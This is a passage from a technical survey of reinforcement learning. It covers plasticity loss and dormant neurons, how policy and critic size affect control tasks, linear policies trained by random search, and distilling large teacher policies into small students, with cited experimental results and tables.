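A neuron's score is its average activity divided by the average for its layer, so a typical neuron scores about 1. A neuron is $\tau$-dormant if its score is at most $\tau$. Most measurements use $\tau=0$, which counts only neurons that output zero on all the sampled inputs. A neuron with a twentieth of the average activity is dormant at $\tau=0.1$, the threshold that Sokar and colleagues used for their remedy, but not at $\tau=0.025$.

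Deep Q-networks (DQN) are a standard method that chooses the action with the highest estimated return. As they learned Atari games, their share of dormant neurons rose steadily, and more updates per step made it rise faster. Dormant neurons mostly stayed dormant, and removing them during training did not affect performance, so the network was in effect shrinking as it trained.

To find out why neurons go dormant, Sokar and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10. The number of dormant neurons fell over time when the labels were fixed, but jumped each time they shuffled the labels during training. They also trained game-playing agents on a fixed dataset. Neurons still went dormant, but fewer did when the targets were fixed as well. This suggests that the main cause is moving targets rather than changing data.

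Silent ReLU neurons rarely recover because they receive no gradient. Other activations avoid this to some extent. In *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning*, Lillo and Cheney (2025) trained image classifiers on one group of classes after another. About 45% of neurons were inactive when the activation's slope for negative inputs was close to zero, and accuracy was highest for slopes between about 0.6 and 0.9. ReLU reached 24.4% accuracy, and a variant with a random slope for negative inputs reached 33.0%. When the classifiers learned all the classes together, the two reached 72.1% and 73.7%, so the choice of activation mattered far more when the task kept changing. Sokar and colleagues saw only a mild decrease in dormant neurons when they replaced ReLU in a game-playing agent.

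Dormant neurons are also associated with slower learning of new targets. Sokar and colleagues took a DQN network with many dormant neurons and trained it to copy a well-performing agent. Its performance got worse as training went on, while a network with fresh weights kept improving. This doesn't prove that dormancy caused the decline, because the two networks differed in other ways too.

### Measuring plasticity directly

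Rank and dormancy are indirect measures. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, instead test how well a copy of the network can still learn. They add a random offset between −1 and 1 to each of its current outputs, train the copy for a fixed number of steps to produce the shifted outputs, and compare the loss before and after:

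$$\text{plasticity}=\frac{L_{\text{before}}-L_{\text{after}}}{L_{\text{before}}}.$$

If the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.1, plasticity is 0.8. The offsets are added to the network's own outputs, so each measurement starts from about the same loss, and measurements from early and late in training can be compared.

In one study, SAC agents were trained on three simulated control tasks, with random noise added to their observations. Noise that averages zero should cancel out over a long run, but less so if the agent relies too heavily on its first experiences. On the four-legged robot, most runs that did no better than random actions had lost almost all their plasticity, and noise made this more common. Most of the loss occurred very early in training.

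The other two tasks fit this account less well. Many agents learning to make a humanoid walk failed under heavy noise even though they had lost little plasticity. On the easiest task, noise preserved plasticity, and the more plastic agents scored slightly lower. Bordne and Biedenkapp also found that the worst failures came from the critic's estimates for the four-legged robot, which abruptly grew out of control under heavy noise, as in the example with the doubling estimate. Standard SAC did not recover from this.

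### Whether wider networks stay more plastic

A small network may have fewer neurons to spare. Suppose a task needs 20 active neurons and a quarter of all neurons go dormant. A network of 24 neurons is left with 18, which is too few, while a network of 100 still has 75. If a shortage of active neurons limits learning in practice, extra width would help protect against it.

Sokar and colleagues tested this by doubling and quadrupling the width of a DQN network. The percentage of dormant neurons stayed about the same, so the wider networks had more active neurons. But they performed only slightly better than the original, and far worse than a network of the original width whose dormant neurons were regularly reactivated. Even with half its neurons dormant, the network four times as wide would have had twice as many active neurons as the original had neurons. A shortage of active neurons therefore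 can't be the main reason these agents learned poorly. The experiment only enlarged a standard network, so it is weaker evidence about networks with barely enough neurons.

Large networks can lose even more of their ability to learn than small ones. In *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), large dense critics developed more dormant neurons, and their gradients shrank towards zero late in training. Large sparse networks, which have only a fraction of the possible connections, mostly avoided both problems and learned well without resets.

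The clearest measurements of how size affects this loss come from language models rather than reinforcement learning. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, excluding those that represent individual words. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of text each time, and repeated the cycle. After each cycle, they trained a copy of each model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly it learned.

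All the models eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese, but the larger ones did so later. The two smallest declined right after the first cycle, and the 83-million-parameter model after the seventh. For a model with $P$ parameters, the decline began after roughly

$$T=1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.83}$$

blocks of text. Doubling the parameters therefore delays it by about 77%, and a model with a billion parameters would start to decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also found a decline in three smaller models that learned all eight languages mixed together, so abrupt changes of task are not necessary for plasticity loss.

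In these models, the share of dormant neurons was a poor indicator of plasticity loss. One layer of the 53-million-parameter model ended up with more than 95% of its neurons dormant, but the 12-million-parameter model lost the most plasticity. In that smaller model, the share of dormant neurons stopped rising after the fifth cycle, while learning continued to get worse.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues cite earlier experiments with small image classifiers in which smaller networks also lost plasticity sooner, so there is decent evidence that size delays the problem in supervised learning. The evidence is mixed in reinforcement learning, perhaps because the network learns from targets based on its own estimates. A larger network only postpones the decline in both settings, so plasticity loss is a weak reason to make a policy many times larger than its task requires.

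Bordne and Biedenkapp cite evidence that preserving plasticity matters more in a SAC agent's critic than in its policy. This is not a reason to enlarge the policy, because the critic can be sized separately and made as large as desired.

### Resets, regrown neurons and normalisation

The simplest remedy is to give some or all of the network's layers new random weights at regular intervals while keeping the replay buffer. The agent briefly performs worse, then relearns from the experience stored in the buffer. Nikishin and colleagues tested these resets on SAC and on two methods that learn from images, SPR for Atari games and DrQ for simulated robots. The table shows the average of the middle half of the scores.

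| Method | Tasks | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | 26 Atari games | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC | simulated control | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ | simulated control from images | 569 | 762 |

Resets raised scores by 26% to 34%. The benefit grew with the number of updates per step, and for SAC at 32 updates per step, resets more than doubled the score. Emptying the replay buffer as well hurt performance a lot, which suggests that resets help because the network relearns old data with fresh weights.

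The temporary drop in performance could be dangerous on a real robot. Maheshwari and colleagues avoid it by training two networks. One acts while the other learns from the same experience. At each reset, the acting network gets new weights and the trained one takes over, so a newly reset network never controls the agent. The table gives the average return over all of training on four simulated control tasks, rounded to the nearest ten.

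| Updates per step | SAC | Ordinary resets | Group of networks reset in turn | AltNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 430 | 470 | 510 | 540 |
| 4 | 410 | 570 | 580 | 620 |

AltNet did almost as well when the researchers shrank its two networks so that together they had no more parameters than the single SAC agent, so its advantage doesn't come from extra size. They also tested AltNet with PPO, a policy gradient method, on a simulated four-legged walker, using networks with two layers of only 64 neurons. Ordinary PPO reached a moderate score and then declined, while AltNet reached nearly twice that score and kept it. Only one of the two networks has to run after training, so AltNet can improve a small policy without making it larger.

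A more selective method, ReDo, resets only dormant neurons. It gives them new random input weights and sets their output weights to zero. If a neuron was completely silent, this leaves the network's output unchanged, but the neuron can now respond to inputs and learn again. Sokar and colleagues tested ReDo on 17 Atari games at one update per step, four times the usual number for DQN. It outperformed both periodic resets and weight decay, and it prevented the collapse that DQN otherwise suffered as the number of updates rose. Resetting the same number of randomly chosen neurons instead made performance collapse.

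Layer normalisation rescales the values in a layer to a standard average and spread for each input before the activation, which keeps neurons from drifting into a range where they no longer respond. Bordne and Biedenkapp found that it mainly kept the critic's estimates from growing out of control but still allowed some plasticity loss. With noisy observations, resets worked best, and their advantage over standard SAC grew with the noise. Adding normalisation to resets made results worse at every level of observation noise, but improved them when the noise affected the agent's actions instead. On the easiest task, neither remedy improved the final score.

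### Why a stalled run need not be at a local optimum

A run that stalls in this way need not be at a local optimum. The critic's targets keep changing, so it has no fixed loss surface on which to settle. In one Atari game, Kumar and colleagues found that the critic's error rose as its rank fell, which would not happen if training had reached a minimum.

A policy can stop improving without being at a local optimum of the expected return, because its updates depend on the critic's estimates of that return. If the critic has collapsed and predicts the same return for every action, the policy stops changing, even when a small change would earn more reward.

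The experiment with the failing agent's replay buffer can also be used to test a small policy, by training new networks of the same size, with fresh weights, on the data that the stalled agent collected. If they do well, the policy was large enough and the data was good enough, so resets are more promising than extra neurons. If they also fail, the cause could be poor data, too small a network or an unsuitable training method, and the previous section's checks on starting states and policy class can help narrow it down.

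## What experiments show about network size in control tasks

Networks that control simulated robots are small by modern deep learning standards. In a common setup for SAC, the policy and the critic each have two layers of 256 neurons. Researchers have since built agents several hundred times larger, and others have reduced the policy to a single matrix of weights. Many of these experiments change the size of the policy and the critic together, which limits what we can learn from them about the policy, the part one would want to verify.

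### Width and depth

In *Training Larger Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ota, Jha and Kanezaki (2021) trained SAC agents to make Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, run. They tried every combination of five widths, from 128 to 2,048 neurons, and five depths, from 1 to 16 layers. Each result is an average over five runs of a million training steps. At almost every depth, wider networks achieved higher returns. Extra layers did not help consistently, and at a width of 256 they lowered returns.

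Ota and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the loss surface, not to gradients vanishing across many layers. They plotted the critic's loss on a plane in the space of its weights. The surface looked almost convex, like a single bowl, for a critic with two layers of 2,048 neurons, but was much more irregular for one with sixteen layers of 256 neurons.

These plots are weak evidence about policies because they show the critic's error at one moment rather than the policy's return, and they cover only two directions out of about a million or more. The critics also differ in size. The wide one has about 4.2 million weights between its hidden layers, and the deep one has about 1 million.

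A second set of experiments combined wide networks, a separate network that learned useful features by predicting the next state, and many copies of the robot collecting data in parallel. The table shows the highest average returns with SAC.

| Task | Original SAC | Combined method |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,317 | 3,467 |
| Ant | 5,953 | 14,021 |
| Humanoid | 6,093 | 14,858 |

Width accounts for only part of these gains, since the agent also had more data and better features. But when Ota and colleagues reduced the width from 2,048 to 256 on Ant and kept the other changes, the return fell substantially. The larger method made almost no difference on Hopper, which has the fewest observations and controls of the tasks they tested.

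Depth can help under a different kind of training. Wang and Bortkiewicz (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, trained agents to reach given goals without rewards or demonstrations. Increasing the depth from a few layers to as many as 1,024 improved performance on locomotion and manipulation tasks 2- to 50-fold. Their critic learns to distinguish goals that the agent's actions lead to from other goals, rather than to match its own later estimates. Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Dynamic Sparse Training for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, cite evidence that critics trained this way scale much better. The trouble with deep networks in Ota and colleagues' experiments may therefore come partly from how the critic learns.

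### Why plain networks get worse as they grow

A wider network can compute everything a narrower one of the same design can, because its extra weights can be zero. So if performance falls as the network widens, the cause must be training or data.

In *SimBa*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024) widened both networks of a SAC agent, increasing the agent from 0.1 million to 17 million parameters, and tested it on three humanoid tasks. Returns fell as plain networks grew, but rose over the same range when the networks used their own design, SimBa.

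SimBa rescales each observation using its running average and spread, applies layer normalisation, and adds the input of each block of layers to its output. This last step, called a residual connection, lets information pass through the network even if a block contributes nothing useful. On difficult humanoid and dog tasks, residual connections raised the average return by 50 points, layer normalisation by 150 and the full design by 550.

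Lee and colleagues attribute the improvement to a bias towards simple functions. They measured how smoothly an untrained network's output varies with its input, and found that designs with smoother outputs scaled better. This evidence is a correlation across a few designs, and the same design changes also stabilise training in other ways.

In *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic*, Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2024) measured what goes wrong on the dog tasks. Their method, BRO, also uses residual connections and layer normalisation. With these, the agent earned a final return of 764, and the critic's average value estimate was 58. With a plain network, the return was 167 and the average estimate was 120,000. Rewards are at most 1 per step and the discount is 0.99, so the true value should be on the order of 100. The plain network's critic had diverged, as in the earlier example of an estimate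 trained towards a target that depends on the estimate itself.

Improving the critic's design was not enough by itself to achieve high scores. The best version of standard SAC with the improved critic reached only about 25% of the maximum score. BRO, which also explores more optimistically and regularly resets its weights, reached more than 90%. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a successor to SimBa that controls the size of numbers inside the network more tightly. It fixes the length of the weight and feature vectors at 1 and rescales the rewards.

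### Enlarging the policy and the critic separately

Three of these studies also changed the size of one network while holding the other fixed.

| Study | Tasks | Runs per setting | Larger critic | Larger policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nauman and colleagues | 10 control and manipulation tasks | 10 | better, up to about 5 million parameters | little benefit, sometimes worse |
| Lee and colleagues | humanoid and dog tasks | 5 | generally better | tends to be worse |
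| Ma and colleagues | one dog and one humanoid task | 8 | worse with ordinary training, better with sparse connections that change | better with a suitable design and fixed sparse connections |

Nauman and colleagues increased the model from 0.55 million to 26.3 million parameters by enlarging the critic. Returns rose until the model had about 5 million parameters and then levelled off. A 26-million-parameter model with one update per step did considerably better than a small one with fifteen updates per step, in about a third of the time. Several refinements to the algorithm, such as optimistic exploration, helped models with 1 million and 5 million parameters but not the largest one.

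In SimBa's default setup, the policy has one block with a width of 128, and the critic has two blocks with a width of 512. Each block temporarily expands its input to four times its width, so the policy's block has about 131,000 weights and the critic's two blocks have about 4.2 million. The critic therefore has about 97% of the weights in these blocks, and the robot doesn't need it after training, which is especially useful for verification. Lee and colleagues suggest that the policy may be easier to learn than the critic.

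Ma and colleagues got better results with large policies. They tripled and quintupled the policy's width and depth while keeping the critic at 3 million parameters. Large policies without normalisation and residual connections collapsed. When policies had both, and a fixed random 60% of their connections were missing, performance kept improving as they grew. So a larger policy can help, but it needs a design that keeps it stable.

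Their agent has a third part, an encoder, which turns observations into features for the policy and the critic. In the experiments on policy size, the encoder had 37 million parameters. The robot has to run the encoder as well as the policy, so the whole controller is large even when the policy is small. The same applies to the feature network in Ota and colleagues' method.

All three comparisons start with a policy of default size that already performs reasonably well and make it larger, so they don't find the smallest policy that works. If the larger policy brings no benefit, the default was large enough, but a much smaller one might have worked too.

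### Small policies with large critics

*Honey, I Shrunk The Actor* (2021) used an automated search for smaller policies that chose the sizes of the policy and the critic separately (a policy trained with a critic is also called an "actor"). Across several tasks and algorithms, it found policies that performed about as well as the standard ones and were 70% to 97% smaller, provided the critic stayed large. The policy could be shrunk on every task with at least one algorithm, though not with every algorithm.

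For a simulated cheetah with 17 observed quantities and 6 controls, a policy with two layers of 256 neurons and one output per control has about 72,000 parameters. A 97% cut would leave about 2,200, enough for two layers of 35 neurons. The small policies that succeeded were large enough both to express good behaviour and to learn it directly, so the standard policies were larger than these tasks required.

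*Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro, 2025) later reported that smaller policies generally perform worse and that the critics trained with them overfit. This can be consistent with the earlier results, because a search keeps the combinations that work, while shrinking only the policy may produce many that don't.

Mastikhina and colleagues identify poor data collection as one of the main reasons small control policies fail to learn. The critic underestimates returns, so the agent doesn't try actions it would have learned from. A small policy can therefore fail because it collects poor data, even if it could represent a good solution.

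SAC trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates. This standard safeguard against overestimation is a known source of low estimates. Suppose a familiar action is worth 10 and both critics estimate 10. A rarely tried action is worth 11, but one critic estimates 9 and the other 13. The agent uses the 9, chooses the familiar action, and so doesn't collect the data that would correct the error. Nauman and colleagues found that removing this safeguard improved BRO, whose other features already kept the estimates from growing too high.

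Changing the critic also helps to diagnose why a small policy fails. If performance recovers with less pessimistic estimates from the critic, the policy was already large enough to express better behaviour. Mastikhina and colleagues conclude that the critic can do much to reduce these failures. Their evidence counts against the simple explanation that small policies fail because they have too few parameters.

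### Policies without hidden neurons

A linear policy multiplies the observations by a table of weights and has no hidden neurons. For the simulated cheetah, the table would have 102 weights. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) trained linear policies on standard locomotion tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Their method needed no more experience than the best methods of the time and was at least 15 times more computationally efficient than the fastest competing methods that also learned without a model of the environment.

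Their method makes small random changes to the whole policy and keeps moving in directions that raise the return. Let $M$ be the table of weights and $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_N$ random tables of the same shape. If $R$ is the return from a complete run, the basic update is

$$M\leftarrow M+\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[R(M+\nu\delta_k)-R(M-\nu\delta_k)\big]\,\delta_k,$$

where $\nu$ sets the size of the changes and $\alpha$ the step size. There is no critic, so moving targets and diverging estimates cannot disrupt training.

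Random search can still get stuck at a local optimum. In the earlier two-state example with a shared parameter, an agent that goes right with probability 0.2 might try 0.1 and 0.3. The cost is lower at 0.1 (6.06) than at 0.3 (6.66), so the search moves towards the local optimum at zero. Larger random changes can help it escape narrow local optima, but not every poor one.

The scale of the observations also affects how well a policy learns. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that linear policies reached state-of-the-art results on all the MuJoCo benchmark tasks once the search rescaled the observations. Without rescaling, a joint angle might vary by 0.1 and a speed by 10. The same change to a weight would then affect the action a hundred times more if the weight multiplied the speed than if it multiplied the angle, so no single value of $\nu$ would suit both weights.

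Rescaling hardly changes what a linear policy can express, because changing the weights can produce the same effect, apart from a constant offset. The improvement must therefore come mostly from easier training. Lee and colleagues also found this kind of rescaling important for their much larger networks.

The linear results also help to interpret failures of small neural networks. Two ReLU neurons can compute any linear function with one output, so a hidden layer of 12 neurons can reproduce any linear policy for the cheetah's 6 controls. If a network with at least 12 hidden neurons fails on this task and a linear policy solves it using the same observations, the cause is training or data.

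Theory also supports the experiments on linear quadratic problems. Mania and colleagues found a nearly optimal controller for a difficult problem of this kind without knowing its dynamics, and Bhandari and Russo proved that linear policies have no suboptimal stationary points on such problems. The proof doesn't explain why linear policies succeed on MuJoCo's robots, because those robots are not linear systems.

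Success on these benchmarks may be weak evidence of how well a policy would control a real robot. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* suggests that the tasks reward exploiting the simulator's approximations more than learning a reasonable way to walk. Mania and colleagues' results also do not cover the more recent dog tasks, which have 223 observations and 38 controls.

*Adversarial Imitation Learning via Random Search* (2020) later used the same approach to train linear policies to imitate an expert instead of maximising a given reward. The policies generally performed well on MuJoCo locomotion tasks, but not on the hardest robots, Ant and Humanoid, within a reasonable training time. Slow search is a plausible cause, because linear policies can do well on both robots when they learn from rewards. Limited expressive power could also be the cause, because a linear policy that can walk well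 may still be unable to copy a particular expert.

Mania and colleagues ran each task with hundreds of random seeds and found that results varied greatly between runs of the same method. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* shows a wide spread in results over 100 runs on the humanoid. Many experiments with neural networks use five or ten runs per size. If a small policy succeeds in 30% of runs, all five runs will fail about 17% of the time, and all ten about 3%. A few failures therefore cannot show that a policy of that size is unable to learn the task.

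### Removing connections before training

Removing connections instead of neurons also makes a policy smaller. Experiments in reinforcement learning show that choosing which connections to remove at random can work well, especially in large networks, although the choice matters a great deal in image classifiers.

*Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* removed random connections once, before training, from SimBa agents on four difficult control tasks. Agents that started with 109 million parameters earned higher returns as the share of connections removed rose towards 90%, which would leave about 11 million. The best sparse agents scored up to 40% higher than their dense counterparts. In another comparison, agents with more neurons than the best dense agent but the same number of weights, about 17 million, outperformed it.

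In agents of the default size, 4.5 million parameters, by contrast, removing a few connections helped slightly, but removing many hurt performance. The paper concludes that the network needs enough trainable parameters to remain expressive. The experiment can't establish this for the policy, because connections were removed from the policy and the critic together. The poor results could have come from a critic that was too small, or from training that failed to find a good solution the remaining weights could express.

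Ma and colleagues removed connections from the policy separately. At its default size, a policy with 60% of its connections missing from the start of training performed about as well as a dense one. They also cite earlier work showing that policies tolerate much higher sparsity than critics. So some policies can be trained without all their connections, and without first training the full policy to find out which ones to keep.

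Ma and colleagues cite work in which gradually removing connections during training greatly improved agents that only learn values, but the improvement did not carry over to agents with a separate policy. In their own experiments, methods that changed the policy's connections during training often made large policies unstable. Keeping the policy's connections fixed worked better, although changing the critic's connections helped the critic.

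### Separating training from expressive power

Training the same network in a different way is a clear way to test whether it is too small. *Delightful Policy Gradient* (Osband, 2026) did this with a network that identified handwritten digits and had 100 neurons per hidden layer. One version was trained on the correct answers, as in supervised learning, and the other by policy gradient, with a reward of 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. The network's guesses did not affect which images it was given, so it couldn't miss important situations through poor exploration.

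The network made fewer errors when it learned from the correct answers than when it learned from rewards. Its size was the same in both cases, so limited expressive power can't explain the difference. Noise in the gradient explains only part of it. When Osband replaced the estimated policy gradient with the exact one, the network still learned less well than it did with supervised learning.

The remaining problem is that policy gradient improves the network slowly on difficult images. It multiplies the weight each image would have in supervised learning by the probability $p$ that the network already classifies it correctly, so an image with $p=0.9$ gets nine times the relative weight of one with $p=0.1$.

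Osband's remedy multiplies each term in the policy gradient by

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-U\ell}},\qquad \ell=-\log\pi(a),$$

where $U$ measures how much better the result was than expected and $\ell$ is large for unlikely actions. If an action with a probability of 1% turns out well, with $U=0.5$, the multiplier is about 0.91. If it turns out badly, with $U=-0.5$, the multiplier is about 0.09. Training therefore concentrates on rare successes and largely ignores rare failures. Without any change to the network, this closed about half the gap to supervised learning.

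Osband also varied the width from 1 to 2,048 neurons. Both policy gradient methods did best at intermediate widths, and the new one made fewer errors at every width. At a width of 1, the network has to tell ten digits apart using a single number, so limited expressive power is surely part of the problem. Limited expressive power can't explain the worse results at large widths, which may come from the fixed training settings. The comparison with supervised learning used a width of 100, so it doesn't show at what width expressive power stops being the main limit.

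Osband compared a new rule for updating the policy with other rules on 28 simulated control tasks, changing only the rule and running each task three times. On a task that requires a humanoid to run, training with the new rule produced a successful gait, while the policies trained with the other rules stopped improving at lower scores. All the policies had the same architecture, so the weaker ones were large enough to produce a better gait. But each policy collected its own data, so the experiment doesn't show whether the weaker policies failed to learn from good data or never collected it.

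## Copying a large policy into a small network

When a small policy performs poorly, the cause is often its training rather than its size. It may have collected poor data, learned from a bad critic, or failed to find a good solution that its network could represent. A small network might therefore do better if it didn't have to discover good behaviour by itself. In policy distillation, researchers train a large policy (the teacher) by reinforcement learning, then train a small one (the student) to imitate it.

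### The procedure

Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Distillation*, used DQN agents as teachers on Atari games. Their method has four steps:

1. Train the teacher by reinforcement learning, then stop changing it.
2. Let the teacher play, and record what it observes and its output for every possible action.
3. Train the student by gradient descent to produce similar outputs for the same observations.
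4. Replace the oldest recordings with new ones and return to step 3.

A DQN teacher outputs an estimated return $q_T(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in state $s$. A softmax with temperature $\tau$ turns these estimates into probabilities:

$$p_T(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{q_T(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{q_T(s,b)/\tau}}.$$

The student's probabilities $p_S(a\mid s)$ come from its own outputs in the same way, with a temperature of 1. Training minimises the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions:

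$$L=\mathbb{E}_s\left[\sum_a p_T(a\mid s)\,\ln\frac{p_T(a\mid s)}{p_S(a\mid s)}\right].$$

This is zero only if the two policies agree in every recorded state. If the teacher assigns two actions probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the student assigns each 50%, that state contributes about 0.37.

The temperature matters because one action in an Atari game often makes little difference to the final score. If the teacher's values for two actions are 2.00 and 1.98, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 50.5% and 49.5%, so a small error in the student could reverse the choice. Rusu and colleagues used a temperature of 0.01, which gives 88% and 12%.

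A student network can also be trained to reproduce the teacher's estimated returns. On Breakout, a student of the same size as its teacher reached only 34% of the teacher's score this way, compared with 95% when it matched the teacher's action probabilities. Small differences in estimated return decide which action the agent takes, but they barely affect the squared error that the student is trained to minimize.

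Policy gradient teachers already output probabilities, so Green, Vineyard and Koç (2019), in *Distillation Strategies for Proximal Policy Optimization*, left the temperature at 1. Avé, Mets and colleagues (2022), in *Quantization-aware Policy Distillation (QPD)*, used a temperature of 3 for such teachers so that the student would learn more about the second-best actions.

### Whose states the student should learn from

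In the procedure above, the teacher does all the playing, so the student learns only about states that a good player reaches. Once the student acts alone, a mistake can take it to a state the teacher never visited, where it is more likely to make another mistake.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give two bounds that show how much this can matter. Suppose a run lasts $T$ steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and $J$ is the expected total cost. If the student disagrees with the teacher in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the states that the teacher visits, then

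$$J(\text{student})\le J(\text{teacher})+\varepsilon T^2 .$$

If it disagrees in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the states that the student itself visits, then

$$J(\text{student})\le J(\text{teacher})+u\,\varepsilon T,$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over afterwards.

With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $T=100$, the student's total task loss can exceed the teacher's by up to 10 under the first bound, but by only up to 0.1 under the second if $u=1$.

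The square in the first bound comes from mistakes that the student cannot undo. Suppose a student driver has a 0.1% chance of leaving the road at each step, and every step off the road costs 1. Over 100 steps, the expected cost is about 4.9. Over 200 steps, it is about 18.8, almost four times as much, because the car is more likely to leave the road and can spend more steps off it.

Training on the student's own states helps only if the teacher can recover from the student's mistakes. If the teacher could steer the car back within three steps, $u$ would be about 3 and the second bound would be 0.3. If even the teacher couldn't get the car back, $u$ could be as high as 100, which would make the second bound 10, the same as the first.

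Ross and colleagues propose an algorithm called DAgger that collects the necessary data. The student first learns from the teacher's runs. It then acts by itself while the teacher labels each state the student reaches with the right action. The student trains on these labelled states and all the earlier data, and the cycle repeats. Labelling might be tedious for a human expert, but a teacher network can label any state automatically.

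The guarantee for DAgger assumes a strongly convex loss, so that each round of training can find the best policy in the class. A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, so training a narrow student might not find that policy.

In more recent theory, the case for using student-generated states depends on the student's size. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) considers imitation with a logarithmic loss, which is closely related to the divergence above. It gives a guarantee that doesn't get worse as runs get longer if the student can represent the expert's policy; otherwise, performance degrades with length. A student much smaller than its teacher may well be unable to represent the teacher's policy.

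*Distilling Policy Distillation* (Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues, 2019) compared collecting states from the teacher's runs with collecting them from the student's in 1,000 random grid worlds. Students that learned from their own runs matched the teacher better in the states they later visited. An almost deterministic teacher visits few states, so its runs leave out much of what it has learned.

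The usual update reduces disagreement in the states the student currently visits, but does not account for how changing the student changes which states it visits. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that this update is generally not the gradient of any loss. It still converges if the student has separate parameters for each state, but adding the environment's rewards to the update can make training cycle forever. In their example, the student must treat two states alike that its teacher can tell apart, as might happen with a small student. An extra reward that penalises disagreement at the next step restores convergence.

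### What copying makes easier

Distillation removes three difficulties that a small policy faces in reinforcement learning:

- **Exploration.** The student learns from a teacher that has already found the rewards.
- **Delayed reward.** The student has a target for every action, so it doesn't need to work out which of a hundred actions earned a reward at the end.
- **Moving targets.** A fixed teacher always gives the same answer in the same state, whereas a critic's targets change as it learns. If the student generates the states, the mix of states still changes during training.

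Distillation also gives a larger gradient than policy-gradient training when the student is confidently wrong. Suppose there are two actions, worth 1 and 0, and the student picks the better one 1% of the time. The exact policy gradient for that action's score is $0.01\times0.99\approx0.01$. If the teacher picks the better action 99% of the time, the distillation gradient for the same score is $0.99-0.01=0.98$, about a hundred times larger.

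Copying can avoid the trap in the earlier two-state example, where policy search with a single parameter $\theta$, the probability of going right, can get stuck at always going left. If the teacher has learned to go right in both states, the student's distillation loss is $-\ln\theta$, which falls steadily as $\theta$ rises from any positive value to 1. From a low starting value, the student's expected cost still rises before it falls, but this doesn't stop distillation, because distillation minimises disagreement with the teacher instead of cost. This works because the student can express the teacher's final policy in this example.

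Rusu and colleagues suggest that DQN needs a large network partly because the same network has to represent a series of policies during training, whereas a student network only has to represent the last one.

They also compared training methods on networks of the same size and design. One network learned to play three Atari games directly by DQN, and another learned from three separate teachers. The direct network reached 83.5% of the single-game teachers' average score, while the distilled one reached 116.9%. The direct network was therefore large enough to do much better. But learning several games at once adds problems such as different reward scales, so this doesn't show how much distillation helps a small network with a single game.

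### Distilled and directly trained policies

Rusu and colleagues trained single-game students of three sizes on ten Atari games. The table shows the students' scores as an average percentage of the teacher's.

| Network | Parameters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1,693,362 | 100% |
| Large student | 427,874 | 108% |
| Medium student | 113,346 | 102% |
| Small student | 61,954 | 84% |

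The averages combine very different results from individual games. The small student scored 137% of the teacher's score on Seaquest but only 21% on Space Invaders, where the medium student scored 49%. On Q*bert, a student of the same size as its teacher scored 55% more than the teacher. Some students probably beat their teachers because copying smooths out errors in the teacher's estimates.

Rusu and colleagues didn't train networks of these sizes directly. They cite earlier work in which smaller DQN agents performed considerably worse, and suggest that small networks are too slow to exploit rare successes.

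Green and colleagues made the missing comparison, using PPO teachers on the same ten games. They trained small networks directly for 75 million steps and distilled others of equal size from a teacher that had trained for as long. Some of the students then trained with PPO for another 20 million steps. The percentages are relative to the teacher.

| Size relative to teacher | Trained directly | Distilled | Distilled, then trained with PPO |
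|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 88% | 94% | 100% |
| 6% | 84% | 85% | 89% |

At the smallest size, distillation alone made almost no difference, and each method scored higher on five games. At the medium size, direct training scored higher on six of the ten games. The average is higher for distillation mainly because of Q*bert, where the distilled network scored 28,554 and the directly trained one 11,646. Without that game, the directly trained networks would have been about 3% ahead.

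Further training raised the average scores but sometimes undid what a student had learned. On Q*bert, the smallest student's score fell from 23,019 to 12,152. The distilled students also benefited from the 75 million steps that trained their teacher, so the comparison doesn't show that distillation takes less training for a single small policy. These results are weak evidence that small policies cannot be trained directly.

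*Proximal Policy Distillation* (Spigler, 2025) tested a wider range of tasks and student sizes. In its namesake method, the student acts and is trained on the usual PPO objective plus a penalty for disagreeing with the teacher, so it can learn from rewards while it copies. The table compares this method with pure copying from the teacher's runs and from the student's own, with scores given as percentages of the teacher's. Procgen is a set of games with randomly generated levels, and the test levels were new to the students.

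| Student's size | Tasks | Copying, teacher acts | Copying, student acts | Copying and rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About a quarter | Atari | 86% | 94% | 97% |
| | MuJoCo | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| | Procgen | 72% | 78% | 93% |
| Same | Atari | 100% | 107% | 108% |
| | MuJoCo | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| | Procgen | 84% | 88% | 103% |
| 3 to 7 times larger | Atari | 107% | 109% | 110% |
| | MuJoCo | 99% | 100% | 100% |
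| | Procgen | 91% | 96% | 104% |

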